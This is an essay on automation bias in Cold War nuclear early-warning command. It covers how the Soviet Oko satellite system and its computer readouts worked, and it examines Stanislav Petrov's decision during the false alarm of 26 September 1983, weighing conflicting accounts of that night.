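# Automation bias and reliance on computer warnings in Cold War nuclear command

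## How missile warning worked and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends instead of checking other evidence. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, but it was especially dangerous in the command posts that watched for nuclear attack during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each built an early-warning system of satellites, radars, computers and command posts to detect a missile attack and report it within minutes. Much of what the officers in those posts saw was a readout, the processed result on a computer's display rather than the sensors' raw data. Several times, most famously at a Soviet satellite centre on 26 September 1983, the readout showed missiles that did not exist, and someone had to decide whether to believe it.

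Both governments wanted warning because missiles in silos and bombers on runways make good targets. A side that learns of an attack in time can get its bombers into the air and fire its missiles before the warheads land. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, argues that warning therefore had a stabilising effect, since neither side could count on destroying the other's forces by surprise. However, this meant that both sides depended heavily on the sensors being right.

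### How sensors see a launch

A long-range missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts through space until its warheads fall on their targets. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust almost at once, but lose the missile when the engines stop. Ground radars detect the missile and its warheads later, because the curve of the Earth hides them until they rise above the horizon.

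The two superpowers placed their satellites differently. The American ones, the Defense Support Program series, kept pace with the Earth's rotation and looked down on the whole visible face of the planet, so they had to detect a rocket plume against cloud and ground. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the Soviet system, Oko, as nine satellites on elongated orbits that took turns watching the American missile fields. Each satellite viewed the fields sideways, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Podvig calculated that this worked only while the satellite was no more than about 15 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. At higher angles, sunlight reflected off clouds would reach the detector. Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, received and processed the data.

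Operators of missile warning systems can adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero, according to a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. The instruction, summarised in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes detection as finding a launch against background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Where to set the rate is a policy choice. American commanders accept more false reports in return for speed when short-range missiles are aimed at troops abroad, but they apply a much stricter standard to an attack on the United States itself.

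The main protection against false alarms is a second sensor that relies on different physics, which American officers call dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket to an infrared detector, but it gives no radar echo, and a fault in a radar computer produces no infrared signal. A warning that appears on both sensors is probably a real attack, unless something has corrupted both at once. According to Podvig's 1994 article, the Soviet Union could not follow this principle strictly because it never finished its radar network, so it relied more on its satellites.

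### The minutes available

A land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. A submarine can fire from closer in, and according to Podvig, satellites could give at most 15 to 20 minutes' warning of its missiles. Forden and colleagues estimate that radars alone might have given Soviet leaders as much as 15 minutes to decide what to do, and that the Soviet Union added satellites to extend this to perhaps 30. These figures are generous, as Podvig estimates only about 10 minutes for radars on home soil. American radars gave up to 20 minutes because the United States could place them well forward, in Greenland, England and Alaska.

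That gap persisted after the Cold War because of geography. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, plotted flight and detection times for representative attacks. In most of them, the United States would have confirmation from both kinds of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might not have it until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10.

Only part of this time is available for thinking. A crew has to judge the signal, commanders have to confer, the leadership has to choose, and an order has to travel to the missiles. In a timeline of current American procedure from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, radars confirm the attack 10 to 15 minutes after launch and the president has to answer at about minute 17. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports expert estimates of less than ten minutes for the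 president, and cites Ronald Reagan's complaint in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". On such a schedule, people have hardly any time to rework the raw data, so they either accept the readout or reject it.

### When to fire back

How much damage a wrong readout could do depends on when a country plans to retaliate.

Launch on warning means firing missiles because sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The sensors are then the only evidence of an attack. If they are wrong, the launch is an unprovoked first strike, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The advantage is that silo-based missiles escape destruction. Podvig notes in the 2006 article that this also reduces the temptation to use them first for fear of losing them.

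Launch under attack means firing surviving missiles after the first warheads have exploded but while others are still on their way. Warning still matters because it gets leaders on the phone and forces ready, but the explosions confirm the attack, so a false alarm alone is not enough to start a war. American planners saw this advantage early. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, includes a July 1960 paper in which National Security Council staff planners doubted that the country should ever rely on a warning system alone to fire missiles it could not call back. They wanted a reliable network of bomb alarms to report hits.

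Retaliation after impact means absorbing the whole attack and striking back with what survives. Under this policy, a warning is useful but not necessary, and a false one does little harm. The policy does require a force and a command network that can survive the attack. Burr relates a witness's recollection of what happened when an Air Force general, Bernard Schriever, promoted warning satellites as a way to launch on warning. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, answered furiously that the United States would never do so while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that took 10,000 missiles. The anecdote illustrates the trade-off, in which a country buys more missiles than an enemy can destroy so that it does not have to rely on its sensors.

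The American terms can be misleading. In the late 1970s, the US war plan gained an option called "launch under attack", but it provided for firing on electronic warning, which is launch on warning. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected in a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2019) has published. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. Soviet policy is a separate debate. Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet commanders expected to wait for explosions on Soviet soil.

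### Why a false warning is so hard to recognise

Nuclear forces can also go wrong if a crew tries to launch without orders or a fault in the command network triggers a missile. Podvig argues in the 2006 article that designers can prepare for this, because these accidents would look different from a real attack and engineers can build locks that respond to the difference.

During a false warning, every part of the command system works correctly except the sensor or program that made the mistake. Sensors report missiles, computers process the report, officers pass it up and leaders confer, just as they would in a war. For this reason, Podvig ranks a false warning as the hardest accident to recognise and deal with.

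Podvig argues that a false warning could look almost or exactly like a real one, contrary to the general assumption that somebody would notice the difference. Other analysts have argued that in peacetime the political situation would expose the error, since an attack out of nowhere is hard to believe. Podvig partly agrees, but relations between states can sour quickly, and an accident may be severe enough to change the situation by itself. The clue that exposes a false alarm usually has to come from outside the readout, such as a second sensor, the implausibly small size of the attack, or world events that week, so an officer who looks only at the readout will miss it.

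### Automation bias and its two errors

Research on automation bias began with Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of this work, Skitka observes that engineers introduced automated aids to reduce human error, but that the aids might produce a new kind of error.

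Skitka divides these errors into two kinds. An omission error happens when people fail to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not report it. A commission error happens when they act on a machine's wrong report although other evidence contradicts it or, in Skitka's slightly wider wording, without looking at the other evidence at all. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe what amounts to an omission error at sea. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A warning crew would make the same kind of error if it overlooked a real launch because the screen showed no warning. A false alarm can lead to a commission error, in which an officer reports an attack because of the readout while a camera shows an empty sky.

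Skitka designed experiments to distinguish two ways a commission error can happen. People may stop looking at other evidence once they have the machine's answer, or they may see that the evidence contradicts the machine and give it less weight than the machine's report. An extra monitor showing the raw picture, with an order to consult it, might help an officer who would otherwise not look, but it would do little for one who looks and discounts what he sees.

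People can also trust automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse", and they named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) call the reluctance to trust a capable machine a "trust gap" and treat it as the opposite error to automation bias. A warning officer who dismissed a real attack as another glitch would have failed at his job, as would one who reported an attack that wasn't happening.

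### Bias, obedience and justified trust

Suppose a duty officer, who is in charge of a command post during a shift, sees a launch on his computer readout but nothing on a separate monitor, and reports an attack to his superiors. If he accepted the readout without seriously considering the blank monitor, he showed automation bias. If he thought hard about the monitor and privately concluded that the alarm was false, but reported an attack because regulations required him to follow the computer, he acted out of obedience, and his own judgement of the machine may have been excellent. He might also know from long experience that the monitor often misses launches that the computer detects. In that case it is reasonable for him to trust the computer, even if it turns out to be wrong that night.

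To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know not only what the officer reported up the line but also what else he could see, how he interpreted it, and what his orders allowed. Training or a better display may reduce bias, but a rule can be changed only by the people with authority over it.

Automation bias is sometimes hard to distinguish from following orders. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final decision on firing, but they trusted a wrong signal from their radar system. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators counted automation bias among the causes. The investigators also described a culture across the Patriot community of "trusting the system without question", which is close to an unwritten order.

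Justified trust is the hardest of the three to judge, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, and that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. Over 10,000 years, the system would give about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones, so about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. If a grave crisis raised the yearly chance of attack to one in ten, an alarm from the same system would be as likely to be true as false. So even when a system has an excellent technical record, how far to believe its warning depends on things the computer does not measure.

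Podvig suggests in the 2006 article that a good record can even do harm, because operators of the highly regarded American system might not question a false but credible warning. Serious false alarms may be rarer in that system than in the Russian one, yet the overall chance of a launch in response to one may be higher. The argument is conjecture about how operators would behave, but it shows why a more reliable system is not necessarily safer.

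An order to treat the computer's readout as decisive may itself reflect automation bias, if the people who drafted it assumed the computer was right and never tested it against other evidence. The order may instead rest on a sound comparison between the computer and tired people staring at a dim picture at night.

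## The Soviet rule that the computer's readout decided

The best-known account of the rules at Serpukhov-15 comes from Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel who was duty officer there on 26 September 1983, when the computer reported American missiles and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), an article based on an interview with him thirty years later, the protocol required the duty officer to base his decision on computer readouts, and the visual operators, who watched the satellite picture on monitors, were "only a support service". If this is right, the Soviet military had decided in advance that an officer should believe the computer when the visual operators disagreed with it.

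### From the satellite to the duty officer's desk

Each Oko satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across, which focused infrared light onto a solid-state sensor. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, several smaller telescopes on the satellite most likely gave a wide-angle view of the Earth in infrared and visible light, and the operators used them as an auxiliary channel. So the computer and the visual operators probably worked from different pictures of the same scene, and the computer's was probably sharper.

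The satellites circled the Earth twice a day on elongated orbits that took them out to about 39,700 kilometres. Each could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous cover needed at least four. The design allowed for nine, so that several could watch at once and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all. Forden and colleagues write of nine satellites, but this seems to be the design figure. Podvig counts seven in September 1983, and the Soviet Union did not have nine working in these orbits until 1987.

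The satellites sent their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow, where a computer called the M-10 processed them. *Nuclear War* (Libak, 2004), an interview with Petrov for a Danish newspaper, gives the computer's speed as ten million computations a second. The M-10 used the heat of a rocket's exhaust to calculate the missile's type, path and speed, and when and where it would land.

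A detection had to pass a series of checks before it counted as a launch. Petrov told the BBC that there were "28 or 29 security levels". He did not describe each one, but they presumably all used the same satellite data, so an error in the signal could pass every check. The computer also rated the alert's reliability, and that night the rating was "highest".

The duty officer heard a siren and saw a large, backlit red screen with the word "launch" on it. In Libak's version, a red button marked "Start" blinked on his panel, and a light flashed at an American base on a wall map. The Russian word *start* means "launch", so the two versions may well describe the same signal. After several launches, the wording changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Podvig's 2025 paper lists similar grades, from "a single target" through "a group of targets" to "a massive launch". Terminals photographed in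 2012 at Oko's second command centre, in the Russian Far East, also had lights for interference and for a false alarm, so the designers of those terminals expected some alarms to be doubtful. Petrov mentions no such lights in either interview.

The visual operators watched their monitors for a rising missile, which appeared as a bright, funnel-shaped blip that grew longer and then vanished behind the curve of the Earth. Petrov had seen this many times, because the Americans often launched test missiles and spacecraft. The BBC calls the operators "satellite radar operators", but the satellites carried telescopes, not radar.

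The computer's alarm was sent beyond Serpukhov-15 before anyone there had looked at a monitor. Podvig's 2025 paper describes an automatic copy to the command centre of the early-warning army, to which Serpukhov-15 belonged, and apparently onward to the General Staff. Petrov also told Libak that the duty officer at the next command post received the report automatically. An unsigned list, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, disputes how far the alarm went, saying that the data reached the early-warning command post but that no false warning went out to the other command posts that relied on it. In both accounts, the officer one level up could see what the computer had reported before Petrov told him anything.

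### How good the evidence for the rule is

None of these accounts quotes a written instruction. The BBC paraphrases Petrov without citing a regulation. Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent", and most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The evidence for the readout rule is therefore Petrov's memory, as reported by journalists decades later.

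Petrov was, however, an unusually good witness. He was deputy head of a department that worked on the system's programming, and he was filling in for a friend as duty officer that night. He told Libak that he had written the instructions for the technical staff, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the rules about the computer. On the other hand, a stricter rule makes his departure from it look bolder, so an interviewer would naturally prefer the strict version.

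His accounts also vary. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from a Russian nuclear policy institute, points out that in some interviews he said he had been forbidden to use the visual operators' information, while in others he said that their failure to confirm the launches had helped him decide. The two statements are compatible, since an officer can be swayed by information he is forbidden to use, and the BBC interview contains hints of both. The article, however, treats the difference as a sign of embellishment.

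The 2004 interview presents a more serious difficulty. In it, Libak writes that the system was so "raw" that engineers such as Petrov were largely left to judge how to interpret the technical data about an attack. An officer with that much latitude was hardly under a strict order to follow the readout. The regulations may have been strict on paper while everyone knew they did not yet fit the equipment, but neither interview settles this.

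### What the duty officer was deciding

The BBC article is also unclear about what the "decision" was. It describes Petrov's job as registering missile strikes and reporting them, which sounds like passing on a message, but also says the decision rested with him.

PIR Center takes the narrowest view of the duty officer's role. Drawing on letters from Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, it argues that analysing the situation was not one of his duties. When the alarm sounded, he had to report it to the main warning centre, where officers compared it with data from other sensors and, if those confirmed a launch, informed the leaders who could order retaliation. On this view, the readout rule was a harmless division of labour. The duty officer did not need to weigh the readout against what the visual operators saw because others would check it, and Petrov exceeded his authority by offering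 a judgement.

That arrangement is only as safe as the other sensors are reliable. PIR Center is referring to over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches on the far side of the world. Podvig found that these radars disappointed their makers and never played a significant part in the warning system. Поздеев (2019), in *Зона ответственности* ("Area of Responsibility"), gathers the recollections of Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces and chaired the commission that tested the radars. Votintsev refused to accept them. He sent the one near Chernobyl back to its makers, and the one in the Far East joined the warning system in July 1983 although it could detect American launches reliably only in good natural conditions. Both were much better at detecting a mass launch than a single one.

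If such a radar had failed to detect a handful of missiles, that would have proved very little. Ordinary ground radars could have exposed the error, but only once real missiles would have had time to rise above their horizon. Until then, the main centre had little to analyse beyond what Serpukhov-15 had sent it.

Forden and colleagues give Serpukhov-15 a larger role. They write that the centre was "charged with validating" the satellites' warnings before they went to the main command centre. On this account, the duty officer decided whether a warning went any further. The readout rule would then be dangerous, because it would oblige him to commit a commission error by confirming an attack on the computer's word even while his own visual operators saw nothing.

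Podvig co-wrote that article, but his 2025 paper describes a procedure that fits neither version neatly. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, the crew checked the equipment and the visual picture, and the duty officer then sent his assessment. He could not hold the warning back, but he could tell his superiors whether to believe it. This procedure fits Petrov's own story best. Petrov told Libak that when he telephoned the next command post, the officer there said he could see the alarm too and told him to "do your job". The reply suggests that Petrov's job involved more than reporting an alarm both men could already see.

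If Podvig is right, the readout rule would have let an officer call an alarm false because the computer or its software had broken down, which the crew could test for, but would have made it hard for him to report that a working computer was wrong. In September 1983 the crew tested the equipment and the programs and found no fault, so an officer who followed the rule would have had to confirm the attack. The visual picture was the only technical evidence against it.

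Under every version, the decision to fire belonged to people several levels above him.

### Why Soviet designers put the computer first

Oko's designers were particularly proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the data. Their pride makes the rule more believable but does not prove that anyone wrote it down.

A practical argument for the rule was the shortage of time. Podvig argues in the 2002 article that with so few minutes available, assessment and decision have to be "almost automatic". He adds that such a system has to be extraordinarily reliable, because if it raises a false alarm there may be no time to recognise the mistake, let alone correct it.

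Soviet military writers made a similar case for automated command in general. They argued that new weapons had left a commander less time to decide, while the information he needed was becoming more than a person could handle. They looked to computers to close this gap. They still expected people to be important, and thought human creative and problem-solving abilities would grow along with the technology. These arguments supported letting a machine do the calculating, but not ignoring a trained observer who disagreed with it.

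According to Podvig, Oko's main task was to detect a strike large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and it did not have to catch isolated launches. In such a strike, hundreds of rockets would rise within minutes from bases across the United States. People at monitors could not have counted them or worked out where they were going, so it made sense to rely on the computer. The visual operators' opinion was worth much more when there were only a few launches, because they had time to look for each plume. The rule suited a massive attack and may simply have been applied to smaller ones as well.

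It is hard to say how much an empty monitor proved. The operators' view came through smaller telescopes, which might have missed a faint plume that the main sensor detected. Yet the operators had seen many real launches on the same screens and knew what to expect. A count of how often the main sensor and the smaller telescopes had each missed a known American test would show whether the rule was reasonable, but no published account mentions Soviet officers making one.

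The designers built the system to send the computer's readout to higher command automatically, without human approval, while anyone who doubted it had to follow up by telephone. This automatic copy is the best evidence that the readout took precedence over human judgment, since it does not depend on anyone's memory of a regulation.

### On duty before it was ready

This trust was harder to defend because Oko was not a mature system. The Soviet Union planned it in 1972 as part of a combined network of satellites and radars, and the military accepted it for limited service in 1978, when it rarely had more than two working satellites. Podvig worked out from their orbits that until 1981 they could not see the operational American missile bases and were most likely monitoring test launches from California. In early 1981 controllers moved four satellites over the right part of the world. Launches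 in 1982 brought the number to seven, and the military formally accepted the system for service that December.

The satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and this destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before the designers removed the charges in 1983. One satellite launched that July never reached its working orbit, and another destroyed itself in August. The software also had persistent problems. Forden and colleagues report that Petrov thought the military had rushed the hardware into service with its flaws.

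The rush had at least two likely causes. One was that in the early 1980s, Podvig writes, the Soviet Union began moving from retaliation after impact towards launch under attack, which gave early warning a more prominent role. The other was the way Soviet industry delivered weapons. Votintsev recalled that Vladimir Markov, a senior official in the ministry that built the radars, wanted the over-the-horizon stations handed to the troops as quickly as possible, arguing that the faults would show up in use and industry could fix them afterwards. Votintsev added that this often happened and was hard on the crews, who had to stand watch with imperfect equipment while they repaired it. At one site the specification allowed a computer's components 76 hours of running between failures, and military engineers raised that to 600. His complaint was about radars, not Oko, but the same forces operated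 both.

In his letters to PIR Center, Lata wrote that in September 1983 the satellites were "under pilot operation and not introduced into the control loop" and that the officers on duty were inexperienced with the new equipment. His account of the satellites contradicts both Podvig's date of December 1982 and Forden and colleagues, who write that the Soviet Union had that year brought the satellites into its strategic command and control.

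Part of the disagreement may be about words, because the Soviets did not sharply separate testing from service. Votintsev describes a stage, usually about a year long, in which military crews ran a new radar while industry fixed its faults. The Far Eastern radar stood on combat duty although the military never accepted the over-the-horizon system as a whole. Oko could likewise have been officially in service while engineers were still correcting it. Lata's second claim is harder to reconcile with the other accounts, since Podvig and Petrov both describe alarms that went up the chain automatically. If they are right, the system was connected to higher command in at least one sense, although commanders may not yet have agreed to act on its alarms.

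If Lata is right, a strict readout rule would also have been odd, because trials are for comparing a new computer with human observers, not for ranking one above the other.

### What weighed on the duty officer

Petrov told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think before he reported, but he knew that every second he took left the Soviet leadership with less time. Libak estimates that Petrov and his crew of about 100 had eight to ten minutes, including the time needed for equipment checks and telephone calls.

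The two possible mistakes would also have had very different consequences for him. He told the BBC that nobody would have criticised him for reporting an attack. He would have followed procedure, and the report would have gone to other officers, who might still have caught a mistake. If he had called a real attack a false alarm, he said, nobody could have corrected him. An officer who wanted to protect himself would therefore have gone along with the computer whatever he privately thought, and to an observer this would have looked just like automation bias.

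Contradicting the alarm was harder because his superiors at a more senior command post could also see it, and he could not point to any fault in the equipment.

Soviet habits of blame may also have encouraged people to trust the computer. When Libak asked for directions near Petrov's home in 2004, a passer-by refused to believe that such a man could exist. "The system was never wrong. Only the people," he told her. That was one civilian's joke about the Soviet past, but Petrov similarly believed that the investigators had looked for a scapegoat because they did not want to admit that the equipment was flawed. However, the official inquiry reportedly found a fault in the software, so some of the blame did fall on the system.

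Petrov attributed much of the difference between himself and his colleagues to training. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, while the others were professional soldiers who "were taught to give and obey orders". He thought any of them would have reported an attack. Nine years earlier he had been less certain, telling Libak that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently.

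An incident from the mid-1970s gives some reason to doubt the later version. Because of a technical fault, about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and that the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Those who disbelieved this direct command from a machine were professional soldiers too. Their situation was easier in one respect, since staying off alert in a calm year looked like the cautious choice, whereas a warning officer who disbelieved his computer risked leaving the country unwarned.

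In 1983 that risk seemed larger than usual. The United States was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence programme, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, warned the American envoy Averell Harriman about nuclear war through "miscalculation", according to notes published by the National Security Archive (2013). In 1981, as head of the KGB, Andropov had told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. An organisation with that priority will tend to tolerate false alarms. His speech is among documents released by the National Security Archive (2018), which show that some Soviet intelligence officers, commanders and Politburo members feared a Western first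 strike, to varying degrees.

The officers at Serpukhov-15 had few ways to judge this fear for themselves. Petrov told Libak that their training led them to believe the Americans might easily decide to attack. He had never travelled abroad and had no passport. He and his colleagues learned to read English but not to speak it, so that they could not talk to anyone from the West.

However, Podvig writes that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and tended to doubt ambiguous signals, which made them slower to believe an alarm. The unsigned list of false alarms includes six between January 1978 and December 1982, none of them from the satellites. It is unclear how much of this history Petrov knew, because secrecy kept different parts of the nuclear forces from learning about one another's accidents. He told Libak that nothing like the September alarm had happened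 before outside exercises.

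## The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Petrov began a twelve-hour shift at Serpukhov-15 on the evening of 25 September. The first hours were quiet, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), which draws on *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race by the journalist David Hoffman. Just before midnight, the satellite Cosmos 1382 moved into position to watch the American missile fields. Petrov told Libak that he noticed on the monitors then that the line between day and night seemed to cut the United States in half, and that he thought the abrupt change from light to dark might upset the satellite's calculations.

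### The night in order

Shortly after midnight the siren went off and the red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov was sitting upstairs behind safety glass, overlooking an operations room with two large electronic maps. On one map, a light was blinking at one of the nine American bases. He told the BBC that for a few seconds he could not move. He imagined the missile leaving its silo and reckoned that it would arrive in forty minutes. He also thought that a single American missile did not amount to a nuclear war.

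When Petrov stood up, his crew were all looking at him. In a 2015 Associated Press interview, which The Times of Israel published as *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, he recalled that they were close to panic and that he feared everything would be over if panic set in.

About a minute after the first alarm, the siren sounded for a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth. The wording on the screen changed to "missile strike". The computer identified the missiles as Minutemen, the main American land-based missile.

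Petrov called the duty officer at the command post for the whole warning system, about 100 kilometres away on the other side of Moscow, on a direct line. "This is insane," he stuttered. The duty officer, who had the same alarm in front of him, told him to take it easy and do his job. After weighing what he and his crew could see, Petrov telephoned again and reported a false alarm. In the account he gave the BBC, he reported a system malfunction.

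Petrov then had to wait. He said that twenty-three minutes later he realised that nothing had happened and that he would already have known if the attack had been real. He did not make clear whether he was counting from the first siren or from his report. If he meant the siren, real missiles would still have been in the air, since the flight takes about half an hour. Ground radars would have detected them by then, however, so the lack of any radar detection probably ended his doubt. If he was counting from his report, the first warheads would have been due at about that time.

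### Sunlight on high cloud

The usual explanation of the alarm comes from Forden and colleagues, who present it as a guess based on their own analysis of the satellite's position. Cosmos 1382 was near the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, where it was night. It viewed the United States across the Arctic, and the Earth's curvature made the country appear as a thin strip.

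This slanting view should have protected the sensor, because sunlight reflected from near the ground had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbed much of the infrared. High-altitude clouds have little air above them, so more of the infrared they reflect can reach a satellite. This is normally harmless, because a cloud scatters sunlight in all directions and only a small part goes towards any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite so that the clouds acted like mirrors and reflected a concentrated beam at the sensor.

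Forden and colleagues calculate that a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have met the sun at the moment the alarm sounded. Sunlight reflected off high clouds could then have looked like the glow of rocket exhaust. In their account, one cloud after another caught the light, and the computer counted five launches. They write "if there were indeed high clouds", so they inferred the weather over Montana instead of taking it from a record.

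Soviet explanations differ in detail. Podvig writes that the authorities later blamed software that could not handle reflections of the sun. In the recollections Поздеев collected, Votintsev blames a program that its makers had not finished adapting to periods of high solar activity. Yevgeny Gavrilin, an officer in the defence ministry directorate that had ordered the system, thought the alarm came as the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night. He compared the effect to being briefly blinded when driving out of a dim tunnel into daylight.

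Some of these details are hard to reconcile with the time of day. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was afternoon across the whole mainland United States. The line between day and night was still over the Atlantic, although from the satellite's low angle it may have seemed to touch the country. The sun was also well above the horizon in Montana, and a level mirror there would reflect sunlight to a satellite low in the sky only if the sun were low too. The alignment must therefore have been looser than a straight line suggests. The accounts still agree that sunlight caused the false detection and that the software failed to reject it.

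If they are right, the crew's tests found nothing broken because the sensor had detected real infrared light, which the program then misclassified.

### Why Petrov disbelieved the computer

Petrov gave several reasons over the years for judging the alarm false, not all equally good. Some rested on what he could observe that night, while others were judgements about the Americans or the warning system that he could not test in the time he had.

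The small number of missiles seems to have mattered most to Petrov. According to Physics Today, he doubted the warning mainly because the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles. This judgement about American strategy could have been wrong, since a few missiles might have been aimed at Moscow's command posts to clear the way for the rest. It also depended on a missile count from the same computer he was doubting. He was in effect using that count as evidence against the computer's warning of an attack, which anyone with some knowledge of war plans could have done without technical training.

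He gave Libak a broader version of the same argument. The Americans had no national missile defence, so they would have lost at least half of their own population if they attacked the Soviet Union, and he considered them militant but not suicidal. This is a weaker reason because it counts against every possible attack, so an officer who relied on it alone would also have dismissed a real one.

The system was also new, and Petrov knew its weaknesses first-hand. The catalogue entry for King's Collections' *Interview with Stanislav Petrov* (2007) lists among its subjects the system's difficulty in telling light spots, satellites and missiles apart. A general distrust of new equipment would have applied equally on any other night. The line between day and night, which few officers would have thought of, was more useful because it suggested a particular way the satellite might have gone wrong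 within the previous hour.

Petrov's best evidence was that the visual operators saw no missile. Libak writes that this was what made him seriously doubt the computer. Even this was not conclusive, because if the light was bad enough to confuse the main sensor, it may also have made a faint plume hard to see.

Petrov's oddest reason for doubting the alarm was that it had passed every check. Passing more tests normally makes a signal more believable. But he told the BBC that he was "not quite sure it was possible" for the target to get through all 28 or 29 checks under those circumstances. His doubt makes sense if he knew from experience that real launches gave messier results, as he may well have done as an analyst of the system's programs. He did not say how a typical American test launch had scored, so the argument rests on his expertise.

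The radars are harder to count as a reason for Petrov's decision. The Times of Israel reports that he trusted them more than the satellites and that their failure to confirm a launch informed his decision. But the same article notes that they could detect missiles only well after launch, so in the first minutes they would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way. The lack of a radar detection became strong evidence later, during the wait, when he had already reported to his superiors.

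After all this he put the odds at only 50-50, in both the 2013 and 2015 interviews. In 2004 he had sounded surer, telling Libak he was convinced the Americans were not suicidal, but he still spoke of giving them "the benefit of the doubt". If he really thought the chances were even, he rejected the readout because he had to choose which mistake to risk, not because he believed it was false. He also told the next command post flatly that the alarm was false, which was more than he knew. Saying that he could not tell would have been franker, but would have given his superiors very little to act on.

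Petrov said in the 2015 interview that he was only trying to decide how reliable the computer's information was. A film about the night shows him refusing to be the man who starts a war, but he said he had no time for such thoughts.

### Where the accounts conflict

Most of what anyone knows about the night comes from people remembering it ten to thirty-five years later, and on several points they disagree.

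| Point in dispute | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the warning left Serpukhov-15 | Petrov stopped the false data from going to the next command post (Votintsev, in Поздеев) | The data went up, and Petrov then reported it as false (Libak) |
| How long he took | He called after two minutes (a TASS interview quoted by PIR Center) | He and his crew had eight to ten minutes (Libak) |
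| Which base the missiles came from | A base on the east coast (Libak) | Malmstrom, in Montana (Forden and colleagues) |
| Whether he could use what the visual operators saw | The decision had to rest on the readout (BBC) | He weighed the crew's reports and followed his instructions (the unit's commander, in Поздеев) |
| Why he left the service | His wife was ill (Libak) | The army discharged him for revealing the incident (PIR Center) |

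The BBC article is inconsistent about whether Petrov reported anything. It opens with him deciding not to report the launches and later has him telephoning headquarters about a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. Votintsev's account supports them, but he is a poor witness on this point because he also dates the alarm to July and calls it a mass launch. Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded the unit at Serpukhov-15, gives the correct night and remembers single missiles. He writes that the launch data went to the next command post and that Petrov then reported it as false, which is also what Petrov told Libak. Gavrilin adds that the warning stayed inside the warning system and never reached the country's main command posts. Petrov contradicted a warning that others could already see, and most of these accounts are consistent if "did not report" means that he never confirmed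 an attack.

The five alarms came roughly a minute apart, so a call two minutes after the first siren would have come before the last alarm. Petrov may have been counting from the final alarm, or thinking of his first, panicky call. The eight to ten minutes in Libak's article are the time he had available, and he may have used less.

The United States had no Minuteman missiles on its east coast, so Petrov or his interviewer must have got the base wrong. Nobody has produced a record of which light was blinking on the map, and Malmstrom has been inferred from the geometry of the sun and the satellite.

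Sobinov told Votintsev that night that Petrov had acted correctly under the instructions. If so, the readout rule was looser than Petrov later described, and the BBC was wrong to call his decision a breach of duty. However, Sobinov was defending his own unit. He was also irritated by Petrov's later fame, which he calls political speculation meant to stir up fear of Russia's nuclear forces, so he had a motive for making the decision look routine.

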